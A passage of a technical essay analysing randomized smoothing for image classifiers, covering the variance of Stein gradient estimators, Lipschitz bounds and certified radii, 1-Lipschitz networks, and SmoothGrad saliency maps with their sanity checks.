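Training on the average loss makes sense when the goal is to keep that average low. In *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) bound the worst average loss a classifier can have on noisy inputs when someone shifts the whole distribution of images. Their training method therefore averages the loss gradients of the noisy copies, without taking the logarithm of an average.

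Kaur and colleagues' expected-logit objective also averages over noisy copies with equal weights. In this respect it is closer to the objective that failed as an attack than to the one that worked, yet it produced the better images. The best gradient for making an image look like a terrier to a person needn't be the best for changing a smoothed classifier's prediction.

### Why the Stein attack was weak

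Salman and colleagues also ran their attack with the Stein estimator. Since the logarithm doesn't change which image is the best attack, they could minimize G directly and use an unbiased estimate of its gradient. They found the attack "quite weak". Their appendix plots the accuracy that classifiers keep under each version of the attack, for several numbers of noise samples, but doesn't give the values in the text. They conjecture that the estimator's variance is too high and leave the matter to future work.

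The conjecture is easy to test with a calculation. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so that d = 150,528, with σ = 0.5, hard votes and a class that wins half of them (p = 0.5). One term of the Stein estimate is δ/σ² when the vote is 1 and zero otherwise. The squared length of δ is almost exactly dσ², so the average squared length of a term is dp/σ². Averaging m independent terms divides this by m, which gives noise of length

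√(dp/(σ²m)).

With m = 20, the number of copies Kaur and colleagues used per step, the noise has length 123. The true gradient can't be longer than 0.80, because smoothing limits how fast the score can change. The noise is thus at least 150 times as long as the true gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is at most about 0.0065, compared with about 0.0026 typically for a random direction.

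The noise in the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so it takes πd samples, or about 470,000, for the noise to become as short as the longest possible gradient. This number doesn't depend on σ, because a larger σ shortens the gradient and the noise by the same factor. Even with that many samples, the estimate is 45 degrees away from the true gradient.

For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, the same formula gives about 9,700 samples. With 128 samples, the most that Salman and colleagues used with their plug-in attack, the noise in the estimate would be at least 8.7 times as long as the gradient. That much variance is enough to explain a weak attack, though the calculation can't rule out additional causes.

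#### Subtracting the mean vote

Much of the noise in the Stein estimate is avoidable. If every noisy copy votes for the same class, the votes contain no information about direction, but the estimate is still an average of random vectors. Subtracting a constant c from the votes removes this noise without adding bias, because δ has mean zero and so E[δ(F − c)] = E[δF]. The best constant is the mean vote p, which multiplies the variance by 1 − p. Since p isn't known in advance, the sample's average vote can replace it, and dividing by m − 1 instead of m keeps the estimate unbiased.

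The table shows the number of samples at which the noise has the same norm as the largest possible gradient, again for d = 150,528.

| Share of votes for the class | Plain Stein estimate | With the mean vote subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 10% | 490,000 | 440,000 |
| 50% | 470,000 | 240,000 |
| 90% | 4.4 million | 440,000 |
| 99% | 210 million | 2.1 million |

When the correct class has 50% of the votes, subtracting the mean only halves the number. It matters far more for an attack on a photograph that the classifier recognises confidently, because the correct class then has nearly all the votes. Salman and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract anything, so their attack would have been noisiest at the start, on the images that are hardest to attack. Subtracting the mean might have made their attack noticeably stronger, though still noisy.

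Subtraction doesn't help when the target class gets almost no votes, as when PGD starts from a photograph of a cat and the target class is "terrier". If the classifier labels one noisy copy in a thousand "terrier", then 98% of the time none of 20 copies will get that label, and the estimate will be exactly zero.

#### Paired noise

Another remedy is to use each noise vector twice, once with each sign. Each pair contributes δ(F(x + δ) − F(x − δ))/(2σ²), which is unbiased because −δ is as likely as δ. A pair contributes nothing when its two noisy copies get the same vote. Pairing removes the constant part of the score and any curvature that is the same on both sides of the image.

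Pairing can be no better than subtracting the mean, or even worse. If the two votes in a pair are unrelated, both methods give equally noisy estimates for the same number of network runs. If the image lies on a flat boundary between two classes, the two votes always differ, so the second adds no information and pairing needs twice as many runs as subtracting the mean for the same noise.

### Why backpropagation needs so few samples

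Backpropagated gradients contain information from the network's weights, while a Stein estimate is only a weighted sum of random static, in which any structure must come from the weights on the noise vectors. A result known as the Gaussian Poincaré inequality makes the comparison precise. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use it to show why a base classifier with small gradients needs fewer samples for certification. For a differentiable score it states that

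Var[F(x + δ)] ≤ σ² E[‖∇F(x + δ)‖²].

If the score varies a lot over the noise, the network's gradients must be large on average. Specifically, the mean squared length of a backpropagated gradient is at least Var[F]/σ². One term of the Stein estimate, with the mean score subtracted, has a mean squared length of about d·Var[F]/σ², which is d times this minimum.

Backpropagation is therefore the less noisy method unless the base network's gradients are extremely long. If σ = 0.5 and the scores are close to 0 on half of the copies and close to 1 on the rest, the two methods are about equally noisy when the gradients have a typical length of 388. With a gradient that long, changing one pixel value by less than one of its 255 brightness levels could take the probability from 0 to 1. Training with noise should keep a network's gradients much shorter than this, and Delattre and colleagues list it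 among the ways to make base classifiers less sensitive to their inputs. This makes it less surprising that Kaur and colleagues got recognisable pictures with even one backpropagated copy per step.

The method fails on a network that is nearly a step function. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the gradient along some direction is zero on almost all noisy copies and very large on a few. With 20 copies, the gradient in the example is 40 with probability 1/40 and zero otherwise, so the true average is 1, but all 20 gradients are zero about 60% of the time. The paper concludes that the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows at least in proportion to the length of the largest possible gradient. For ordinary deep networks that maximum is hard to compute, and the known upper bounds on it are very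 large. A user who needs a guarantee therefore can't rely on backpropagation, although its typical error may be small.

### Where Stein estimates have worked

Stein estimates have been useful for improving certificates, which requires the gradient's length but not its direction. Cohen and colleagues' certified radius uses only the smoothed score. Their worst case is a classifier with one flat boundary, which has the longest gradient possible for its score. If the measured gradient is shorter, this worst case is impossible and the radius can grow. Levine and colleagues and Mohapatra and colleagues independently found the same improved certificate. For a class with 60% of the votes, the ordinary radius is 0.25σ. If the gradient is known to be zero, the radius rises to about 0.68σ.

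Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that approximating the full gradient usefully and with high confidence would take about 10 billion samples on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. These numbers are far larger than the 9,700 and 470,000 calculated above because a certificate has to hold almost always and the error must be small. By the formula above, the noise with that many samples would be roughly a thousandth of the length of the longest possible gradient.

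The gradient's length is much easier to estimate than its direction, but the length of one noisy estimate is far too large. In the example with 20 samples, its squared length would be about 15,000, while the true value is at most 0.64. Levine and colleagues take two independent noise vectors δ and δ′ and multiply the product of their votes by the dot product δ·δ′. The independent errors cancel on average, so dividing the result by σ⁴ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient's squared length.

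Levine and colleagues average this product over separate pairs, so they need a number of samples proportional to d. Mohapatra and colleagues average δ(F − ½) within each half of the samples, then take the dot product of the two averages. This pairs every sample in one half with every sample in the other, and the number needed grows only with the square root of d. In the ImageNet example, the noise in the dot product falls to the squared length of the longest possible gradient at about 600 samples per half, compared with 240,000 samples for the gradient itself.

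The gains in practice were small. Levine and colleagues tested their version on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and saw significant improvements only with at least 10 million samples per image. Mohapatra and colleagues used 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. Their radii improved only marginally for changes of limited Euclidean length, but substantially for changes to a single colour channel. The estimators are only part of the reason the gains were small. Levine and colleagues proved that no certificate based on the score and its gradient alone can do better than theirs, and even with exact values, theirs adds little when a class already has most of the votes.

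Levine and colleagues also developed a certificate from paired noise, called dipole smoothing. It counts how often the copies x + δ and x − δ get the same vote. A shift can't move the image towards both copies at once, so pairs in which both are misclassified are less dangerous than the ordinary certificate assumes. The method doesn't estimate a gradient, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on d. It modestly improved certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, particularly at a million samples per image.

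### Could a Stein estimate draw a terrier?

The gradient's length doesn't show what the gradient looks like, so these certificates are not evidence about perceptual alignment. Salman and colleagues used the Stein estimator for attacks and judged it by accuracy. Kaur and colleagues made all their pictures with backpropagation. The certificate covers the votes of a hard-voting classifier but not the average logit, so an aligned gradient computed from those votes would be interesting.

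The main obstacle to making such a picture is the amount of computation. If each of 300 steps used about 240,000 votes, which at best would make the noise as long as the gradient, the whole picture would need about 71 million runs of the network. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reached when certifying ImageNet images, this would take about 22 hours on one graphics card. The early steps would need far more votes, because the target class starts with almost none.

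Using probabilities or logits instead of votes would solve the problem of missing votes but not the problem of dimension. Any score's variance under the noise is at least σ² times the squared length of its smoothed gradient. The Stein estimate with the mean subtracted therefore needs at least about d = 150,000 samples before its error is as small as the gradient. A score that changes linearly over the noise reaches this minimum.

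Taking many steps with few samples each, so that the noise averages out, would help an attacker more than someone who wants a picture. With 20 votes per step, steps of length 0.7 and fresh noise each time, 300 steps would move the image at most about 1.4 along the gradient and about 12 in random directions. If the boundary were flat, the move of 1.4 would raise the class from 50% of the votes to over 99%, and the random part would hardly affect the votes. To a viewer, the change would look like faint static. This also requires fresh noise at each step. In adversarial training, Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise vectors at every step, and with the Stein estimator this would confine the whole change to combinations of a few static patterns.

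Estimating only the coarse part of the gradient would take fewer samples. Mohapatra and colleagues' estimators for a single colour channel project the noise onto that channel, so the number of samples needed depends on the number of pixel values in the channel instead of d. Similarly, averaging the noise over blocks of four by four pixels would reduce the number of dimensions from 150,528 to 9,408 and cut the samples needed by a factor of 16, provided the gradient lies mostly in those coarse patterns. Kaur and colleagues obtained single coherent objects at high noise levels, which makes this condition plausible for classifiers with a large σ.

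## How far smoothing's Lipschitz bound explains the images

Stein's lemma also limits how fast a smoothed score can change as the image changes. This limit, the Lipschitz bound, may partly explain the pictures that Kaur and colleagues made. Because a tiny change to an image can't raise its score for "terrier" by much, PGD has to make a large one. But the bound doesn't determine whether that large change will look like a terrier.

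### Deriving the bound

Let F be the base classifier's score for one class, between 0 and 1, let G be its average over the noise δ, and let u be a vector of length 1 in any direction. By Stein's lemma, G rises along u at the rate

u·∇G(x) = E[(u·δ) F(x + δ)]/σ².

Since F is at most 1, this rate is at most E|u·δ|/σ². The product u·δ is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The direction u could be the gradient's own, so

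‖∇G(x)‖ ≤ √(2/π)/σ.

Salman and colleagues prove the bound in this form for σ = 1, and *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) states it for any σ.

The bound is twice as large as it needs to be. Because the noise has mean zero, subtracting ½ from F leaves the gradient unchanged, just as subtracting the mean vote left the Stein estimate unbiased. F − ½ is at most ½ in size, so the bound halves to 1/(σ√(2π)), which at σ = 0.5 is 0.80 instead of 1.60. It can't be lowered further, because the one-pixel classifier in the previous section has a smoothed gradient of exactly this size.

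Delattre and colleagues reached the same constant by assuming that the base classifier is Lipschitz, and they attribute the factor of two to this assumption. The subtraction shows the assumption is unnecessary, so the smaller constant also holds for one-class votes. Knowing the base classifier's steepest slope L still tightens the bound if L is small. At σ = 0.5 and L = 0.80, their combined bound limits the smoothed slope to 0.63.

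#### A limit that depends on the score

A smoothed score close to 0 or 1 can't change as fast as one near 50% can. Suppose that G(x) = p. The base classifier that makes G rise fastest along u must have scores that average p over the noisy copies, and a score contributes more to the rise on a copy with a larger u·δ. This classifier therefore gives a score of 1 to the share p of copies with the largest u·δ and 0 to the rest. Salman and colleagues prove this by showing that any other classifier with the same average could make G rise faster by moving some of its score to copies with a larger u·δ.

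The resulting slope is b(p)/σ, where b(p) is the height of the standard Gaussian curve at Φ⁻¹(p). At σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.80 when p is 50%, 0.35 when p is 10% and 0.05 when p is 1%. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/b(p), so by the chain rule the two heights cancel:

‖∇Φ⁻¹(G(x))‖ ≤ (1/b(p)) · (b(p)/σ) = 1/σ.

In other words, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score is 1/σ-Lipschitz, whatever the score.

The certified radius follows in a few lines. Let the top class have smoothed probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. A change of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ. The prediction can flip only when the two meet, which requires

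2r/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B),

and the smallest r that satisfies this is the certified radius R that Cohen and colleagues proved.

The simpler bound of 0.80 certifies a smaller radius because it allows the class probabilities to change at the maximum rate over the whole distance. With probabilities of 99% and 1% at σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.61, compared with 1.16 from the sharper bound. Salman and colleagues write that their two bounds agree when the gap between the classes is small. But when both probabilities are close to 50%, the simpler bound with their unhalved constant gives half the radius of the sharper one, and the two agree only once the constant is halved.

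### How far PGD has to move the image

Raising a class's score from 1% to 99% raises Φ⁻¹ of the score from −2.33 to 2.33, a rise of 4.65. At σ = 0.5, smoothing limits this rise to 2 per unit of distance, so the image has to change by at least 2.33. An ordinary network has no minimum that holds regardless of its weights, and the change required is often tiny.

| Noise level σ | Shortest change that can raise a class from 1% to 99% | The budget of 40 as a multiple of it | Change per pixel value if spread evenly, in brightness levels out of 255 |
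|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 34 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.65 | 9 | 3.1 |

The last column shows that "not tiny" refers only to Euclidean length. A change of 2.33 spread evenly over a whole photograph shifts each pixel value by one or two brightness levels, too little to notice. Salman and colleagues use the same conversion to turn their certificates into guarantees about individual pixel values. A radius of 1.5 covers every change of at most one level per value, and their best ImageNet classifier certified 38% of images at that radius.

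The bound also allows PGD to finish in far fewer than the 300 steps that Kaur and colleagues ran. With steps of length 0.7, a class that starts at 1% could reach 18% after one step, 68% after two, 97% after three and over 99% after four. Real gradients may be much shorter than the limit, so the class probably takes more steps than this, but the bound doesn't require PGD to use most of its budget.

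### Do large changes have to be meaningful?

Smoothing's Lipschitz bound explains why PGD has to make a large change to raise a class's score, but not why that change adds the class's features. In an ordinary network, PGD can raise the score by adding a faint pattern that means nothing to people. Smoothing rules out such patterns below a minimum length. The last step of the explanation is that the large changes that raise the score for "terrier" are the ones that add terrier features. This doesn't follow, because a change can be both long and meaningless. The budget of 40 allows a meaningless change 17 times as long as the minimum.

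#### The ordinary network also made a large change

In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary network's grainy images used the same budget of 40 as the two robust networks' images and ended up just as far from the originals. The changes differed in direction rather than size, so a larger change doesn't explain why the smoothed network produced terriers.

PGD also takes steps of a fixed length, so it ignores the gradient's length, which is the only property of the gradient that the bound limits. If smoothing made every gradient a hundred times shorter without changing its direction, PGD would produce the same images.

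#### A classifier that detects static

The bound holds for every base classifier, as Cohen and colleagues emphasize, including useless ones. Let w be a pattern of random static, scaled to length 1, and let the base classifier vote "terrier" whenever w·x exceeds a threshold c. The smoothed score has an exact formula,

G(x) = Φ((w·x − c)/σ).

The slope of Φ⁻¹(G) is 1/σ everywhere, so this classifier meets the Lipschitz bound exactly. If it gives the same label to 99% of an image's noisy copies, its certified radius is 1.16, the same as for an excellent terrier detector whose top class gets 99% of the votes and whose runner-up gets 1%. But the gradient points along w at every image, so PGD would add static until it used up its perturbation budget.

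The derivation shows why such a classifier is possible. Because Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions, the derivation gives the same limit for every direction u. The limit therefore can't favour the terrier direction over the static direction.

#### Smoothing a linear score

For a linear score, averaging has no effect at all. If F(x) = w·x + b, then

E[w·(x + δ) + b] = w·x + b,

because the noise averages to zero. The gradient is w before smoothing and w afterwards, at any noise level. If the weights of a linear classifier look like static, the gradients of its smoothed logits look like static too. In the two-class case, turning the linear score into a probability or a vote before averaging changes only the gradient's length. Smoothing then yields certificates for a classifier whose gradient direction never changed. Training on noisy images can change w itself, but that is an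 effect of training, and the bound applies with or without it.

Deep networks are not linear, so averaging can change the direction of their gradients. The example only shows that it doesn't have to.

#### The experiment climbed logits

Because the bound doesn't cover logits, it sets no minimum distance for the expected-logit objective, which produced the best pictures. If a linear logit has a gradient of length 1,000, changing the image by 0.01 can raise the logit by 10, with or without smoothing. The minimum of 2.33 applies to the cross-entropy objective, which produced less convincing pictures. The difference in step length weakens that comparison but doesn't favour an explanation based on the bound.

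The bound also covers only changes to the input that received the noise. Li and colleagues use it to score the robustness of ordinary classifiers without attacking them. They feed Gaussian noise to an image generator, run the classifier on the generated images, and average how far the correct class leads. Their proof applies the bound to changes in the pixels of those images, but the noise went into the generator, so the bound limits how much the average changes when the generator's input shifts. For example, a generator that always returned the same picture would not smooth the pixels at all. The Lipschitz bound therefore doesn't certify their scores, though the scores may still rank classifiers usefully, and after calibration they agree well with attack-based rankings on CIFAR-10.

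### Averaging over noise doesn't blur the image

Randomized smoothing averages the classifier's scores over many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added. Gaussian blur also averages with Gaussian weights, but it averages neighbouring pixels within a single image, which removes fine detail. Because smoothing doesn't blur the image, blurring can't explain why its gradients show large shapes instead of static.

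What smoothing removes is rapid variation in the score as the image changes. This is easiest to see with a score that varies as a wave, cos(k·x), where k has one entry per pixel value and can therefore be displayed as a picture. Averaging over the noise gives

E[cos(k·(x + δ))] = exp(−σ²|k|²/2) cos(k·x).

Smoothing weakens the wave but keeps its shape and direction. Its wavelength, the distance the image has to move along k before the score repeats, is 2π/|k|. At σ = 0.5, a wave that repeats every 1 unit keeps 0.7% of its strength, one that repeats every 2 units keeps 29%, and one that repeats every 5 units keeps 82%. One can build very general functions from such waves, so the formula also describes what smoothing does to deep networks. Salman and colleagues note that this operation is known as the Weierstrass transform.

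The damping depends only on the length of k, not on what k looks like as a picture. If a score rises slowly as a one-pixel checkerboard pattern in the image gets stronger, smoothing leaves this trend almost intact and the gradient is still a checkerboard, though a mild blur of the photograph would erase the pattern. Smoothing does remove rapid swings in a score as the whole photograph gets brighter, although overall brightness is the coarsest feature a picture has.

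Damping may still contribute to the images in a way that the Lipschitz bound can't, because damping also applies to logits. A wave that reverses its slope at every PGD step of length 0.7 has a wavelength of 1.4, and smoothing with σ = 0.5 reduces its amplitude to 8%. Averaging therefore removes much of the gradient that would push the image back and forth, and leaves the slow trends that add up over hundreds of steps. These trends produce a terrier only if they already resemble one in the base network.

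### Networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

Unlike the static detector, the smoothed ResNet-50 recognises objects, but this accuracy constrains its gradient only weakly. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a terrier are 100 apart, an average difference of about 0.26 per pixel value, and that the terrier probability is 1% for the first and 99% for the second. Along the line between them, Φ⁻¹ of the score has to rise by 4.65, an average of 0.047 per unit of distance. At σ = 0.5 the bound allows 2 per unit. A gradient of the maximum length would therefore need only about 2% of its length to lie along the line, and the rest could be static.

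If the score rises as fast as the Lipschitz bound allows along the whole straight line from one photograph to the other, the gradient on that line has no component in any other direction. Some networks are trained with an objective that pushes them towards this condition, and their gradients look meaningful to people.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study networks whose output can never change by more than the distance the image moves. They enforce this limit in every layer, without adding noise. For two classes, the sign of the output f(x) gives the prediction and its absolute value is a certified radius, with no sampling needed. The training loss rewards a larger difference between the average outputs of the two classes and penalizes images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

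The first part comes from optimal transport, the problem of moving one set of points onto another with the least total distance. The optimal plan pairs each image x of one class with an image z of the other. The outputs of a 1-Lipschitz function at x and z can differ by at most ‖x − z‖. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality implies that the best function's outputs differ by exactly this distance for every pair. Its output therefore changes at the maximum rate of 1 along the whole line from x to z, and since its gradient can't be longer than 1, the gradient has to lie along this line. Serrurier and colleagues prove that this remains true when the loss includes the second part.

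The objective is essential to this result, because being 1-Lipschitz doesn't constrain the direction of the gradient. Dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant L, if L is finite, makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions or gradient directions, so gradients that looked like noise still do.

#### How well the trained networks match the theory

On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues compared the gradients of their constrained ResNet-50 with a dataset of the image regions people find important for recognising objects. The gradients matched the human data better than those of more than 100 other networks, including a ResNet-50 trained specifically to match human judgments. Gradient ascent on a class score produced recognisable goldfish and butterflies, while the ordinary network's pictures were mostly noise. The constrained network was less accurate, classifying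 67% of test images correctly against 75% for the ordinary one.

Following the gradient from an image to another class worked better on simpler datasets. It turned a handwritten 0 into a 5 and changed a face's expression, but the ImageNet examples were less clear. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to define a transport plan between every pair of ImageNet's thousand classes.

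Results from their networks partly support the damping formula, under which averaging should barely affect a function that already varies slowly. On photographs of faces, the distance between the raw gradient maps and those averaged over noisy copies of the image was about 450 times smaller for the constrained network than for the ordinary one. On ImageNet it was only 14% smaller, which is weak support for their claim that these networks make such averaging unnecessary.

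It is unclear how much of the alignment comes from the transport objective. The ordinary networks used a cross-entropy loss, a different activation function and batch normalization, so the comparison changed several things besides the Lipschitz limit. The most useful missing control is the same 1-Lipschitz network trained with cross-entropy. Serrurier and colleagues mention that Fel and colleagues claimed better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks without the transport loss, though only on their own metrics. This suggests the architecture may help too.

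The theorem also describes the best possible function, which a trained network only approximates. With a finite set of training photographs, the line from x to z connects two photographs, and following it would fade the first into the second. The gradients that Serrurier and colleagues show for cats emphasize the eyes and nose instead. The trained network has probably learned something more general than the transport plan for its training images, and the proof doesn't explain why the resulting gradients should look right to people.

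Noise training has no counterpart to the transport objective. It uses cross-entropy, and once the network classifies the noisy copies confidently, a steeper score lowers that loss very little. In the example of the two photographs 100 apart, a smoothed classifier can reach 99% with a small fraction of the slope that the bound allows. The optimal-transport argument therefore doesn't apply to smoothed networks, even though their scores have a similar limit.

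## SmoothGrad: averaging the gradients of an ordinary classifier

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) provided evidence about averaging without noise training two years before Kaur and colleagues' experiment. In *SmoothGrad*, they averaged the gradients of ordinary classifiers for a different purpose, which was to make clearer saliency maps. These are pictures of how strongly each pixel influences a classifier's score.

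The simplest saliency map is the input gradient of a class's score, displayed as an image. For ordinary networks it is speckled, and its bright pixels match the object only roughly. SmoothGrad instead averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image. This is the backpropagation estimator applied to the class's score S. Its expected value is exactly the gradient of the smoothed score E[S(x + δ)], provided that the gradient of S grows no faster than a polynomial, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) specifies. If S is the logit, the map estimates the gradient that Kaur and colleagues followed. Each of their 300 steps in effect computed a SmoothGrad map for the target class, rescaled it and added it to the image.

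The identity needs the signs of the gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because a ball has positive gradients when it is white on a dark background and negative gradients when it is dark on a bright one. Absolute values taken after averaging still show the size of the smoothed gradient, but absolute values taken on each copy before averaging do not. If a pixel's gradient is +3 on half of the copies and −3 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. PGD also cannot use a map without signs, because the map does not show whether to brighten or darken a pixel.

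### Why the speckle disappears

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate this, they moved a photograph along a short line towards a copy with noise too faint for people to see. The network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely.

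Averaging reduces such swings. If a pixel's gradient has a steady part of 1 and a fluctuating part with a standard deviation of 5, the gradient at one noisy copy is mostly fluctuation. Averaging over 50 independent copies shrinks the fluctuation to 0.7, so the steady part stands out. The choice of σ determines which parts count as steady. By the damping formula for waves, σ = 0.15 reduces a wave in the score that repeats every 0.5 units of distance to 17% of its strength, but leaves one that repeats every 2 units at 89%.

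Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best balance between a clean map and one that kept the structure of the photograph. That is a σ of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, lower than any level Kaur and colleagues used. The best level varied from image to image, and the maps changed little when they averaged more than 50 copies. Researchers still use similar settings. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how the pixels of a training image influence a later prediction, uses 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

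Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because no one knows what a correct map looks like. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the photograph. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave sharper maps on some images but often failed on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most.

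#### Noise in training, noise in averaging, or both

They also trained networks on noisy images, for both handwritten digits and ImageNet, and compared all four combinations of training with or without noise and averaging or not averaging the gradients. Noise training and averaging each sharpened the maps on their own, and using both gave the most coherent maps. Kaur and colleagues compared a smoothed network with an ordinary one but did not test noise training or averaging alone. The table combines the two studies.

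| Base classifier | Gradient at the clean image | Gradient averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Speckled map; following it gives a grainy photograph | Sharper map; Kaur and colleagues did not follow it |
| Noise training | Sharper map; Kaur and colleagues did not follow it | Sharpest map; following it gives the target class |

Averaging and noise training each improve the look of a single map, and each works without the other. This finding doesn't carry over to generated images, because Smilkov and colleagues computed each map at a real photograph, for an object already in it. Averaging could remove the speckle from an ordinary network's gradient and still leave the gradient too weak or vague to build an object. Settling this requires following the averaged gradient, which later work on backdoored classifiers did for networks that had not trained on noise.

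### The same gradient from a linear fit

A different family of explanations produces the same map. LIME explains one prediction by perturbing the input many times, recording the classifier's outputs, and fitting a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analysed a version called C-LIME, which uses Gaussian perturbations, weights them equally and fits a plain linear model whose coefficients are the explanation.

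Take the linear model b + w·δ, where δ is the noise added to the image x, and choose b and w to minimize

E[(F(x + δ) − b − w·δ)²],

where F is the classifier's score. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[F(x + δ)], which is the smoothed score. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives σ²w = E[δ F(x + δ)], because the noise has mean zero and variance σ² in each pixel value. Therefore

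w = E[δ F(x + δ)]/σ²,

and by Stein's lemma this equals E[∇F(x + δ)], the SmoothGrad map. The best linear description of a classifier under Gaussian noise consists of the smoothed score and its gradient. Agarwal and colleagues prove the result for noise with any invertible covariance matrix, not only for noise that is equally strong in every pixel.

The equivalence between SmoothGrad and the linear fit is stated for any function, but it holds only when the score has no jumps. For hard votes, the SmoothGrad map is zero everywhere, and only the linear fit matches the gradient of the smoothed classifier.

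The two methods also need very different numbers of samples. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples for each method. The bound for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of the number of input features, while the bound for C-LIME grows roughly in proportion to it, much as the Stein estimator needs far more samples than backpropagation. In their experiments the two explanations agreed after about 100 perturbations, but the data had 2, 11 and 15 input features and the networks had ten units per layer. A linear model of a 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,529 unknowns, including the intercept b, so infinitely many models fit 50 noisy copies perfectly.

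#### How much the map can change

Agarwal and colleagues also show that SmoothGrad maps of nearby images can't differ much. If no gradient of F is longer than L, they put the limit at L/(2σ) per unit of distance between the images. This limit is too low. The one-pixel score |x − 0.5| has L = 1, but its smoothed gradient changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0.5. Applying the proof of the Lipschitz bound for smoothed scores to the gradient gives a limit of 0.80L/σ, so their conclusion holds with a larger constant. For an ordinary network, L may be so large that the limit is of little use.

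### Is a sharper map a truer one?

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the speckle is an artefact or accurately shows how the network decides, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still treated the question as open eight years later. Adversarial examples suggest that at least part of the speckle is accurate, because they show that an ordinary network does respond to such patterns. Averaging hides some of these patterns. The SmoothGrad map then describes the smoothed classifier correctly, but nobody has deployed that classifier, and the network people do use still responds to the hidden patterns.

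Some evidence suggests that averaging improves more than the maps' appearance. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Akata and colleagues (2022) used generative models to estimate which small changes turn a realistic image into another realistic image. On datasets that included CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, SmoothGrad maps lay closer to the directions of these changes than raw gradients did. Good accuracy on new images was not enough to produce this alignment, and adversarial training improved it on every dataset. However, a map that aligns with realistic changes may still not show what the network relies on.

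#### Sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorized over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that barely changes in these tests can't explain what the network learned.

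Guided BackProp failed. On an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, its maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Plain gradients passed both tests, and SmoothGrad maps of them also changed substantially when the labels were random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, so someone looking only at the pictures could have missed the change. The signs of the map, however, no longer matched the original at all.

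Outlines can survive because they come from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one 3-by-3 filter, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby responses are positive. In a uniform region the responses are all alike and the map is flat, while at an edge the pattern changes and the map shows a line, whatever the filter's weights are. A sharp gazelle in a saliency map may therefore get its shape from the photograph. This objection does not apply to generated images, because neither the photograph of a cat nor the blurry seed contains the terrier that appears.

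Passing these tests is only weak evidence for SmoothGrad, and the tests themselves have been criticized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. In its alternative test, each image contains two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one network is trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both did so, so such tests give little reason to prefer one to the other. This result answers part of the case against Guided BackProp, but it doesn't show that every pixel in a map matters.

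#### Removing the highlighted pixels

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tests a method by removing the pixels it ranks as most important, retraining the network on what is left, and measuring how much accuracy falls. A better ranking causes a larger drop. Plain SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, despite needing many times as much computation, and the single map was no better than a random choice of pixels. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance over the noisy copies.

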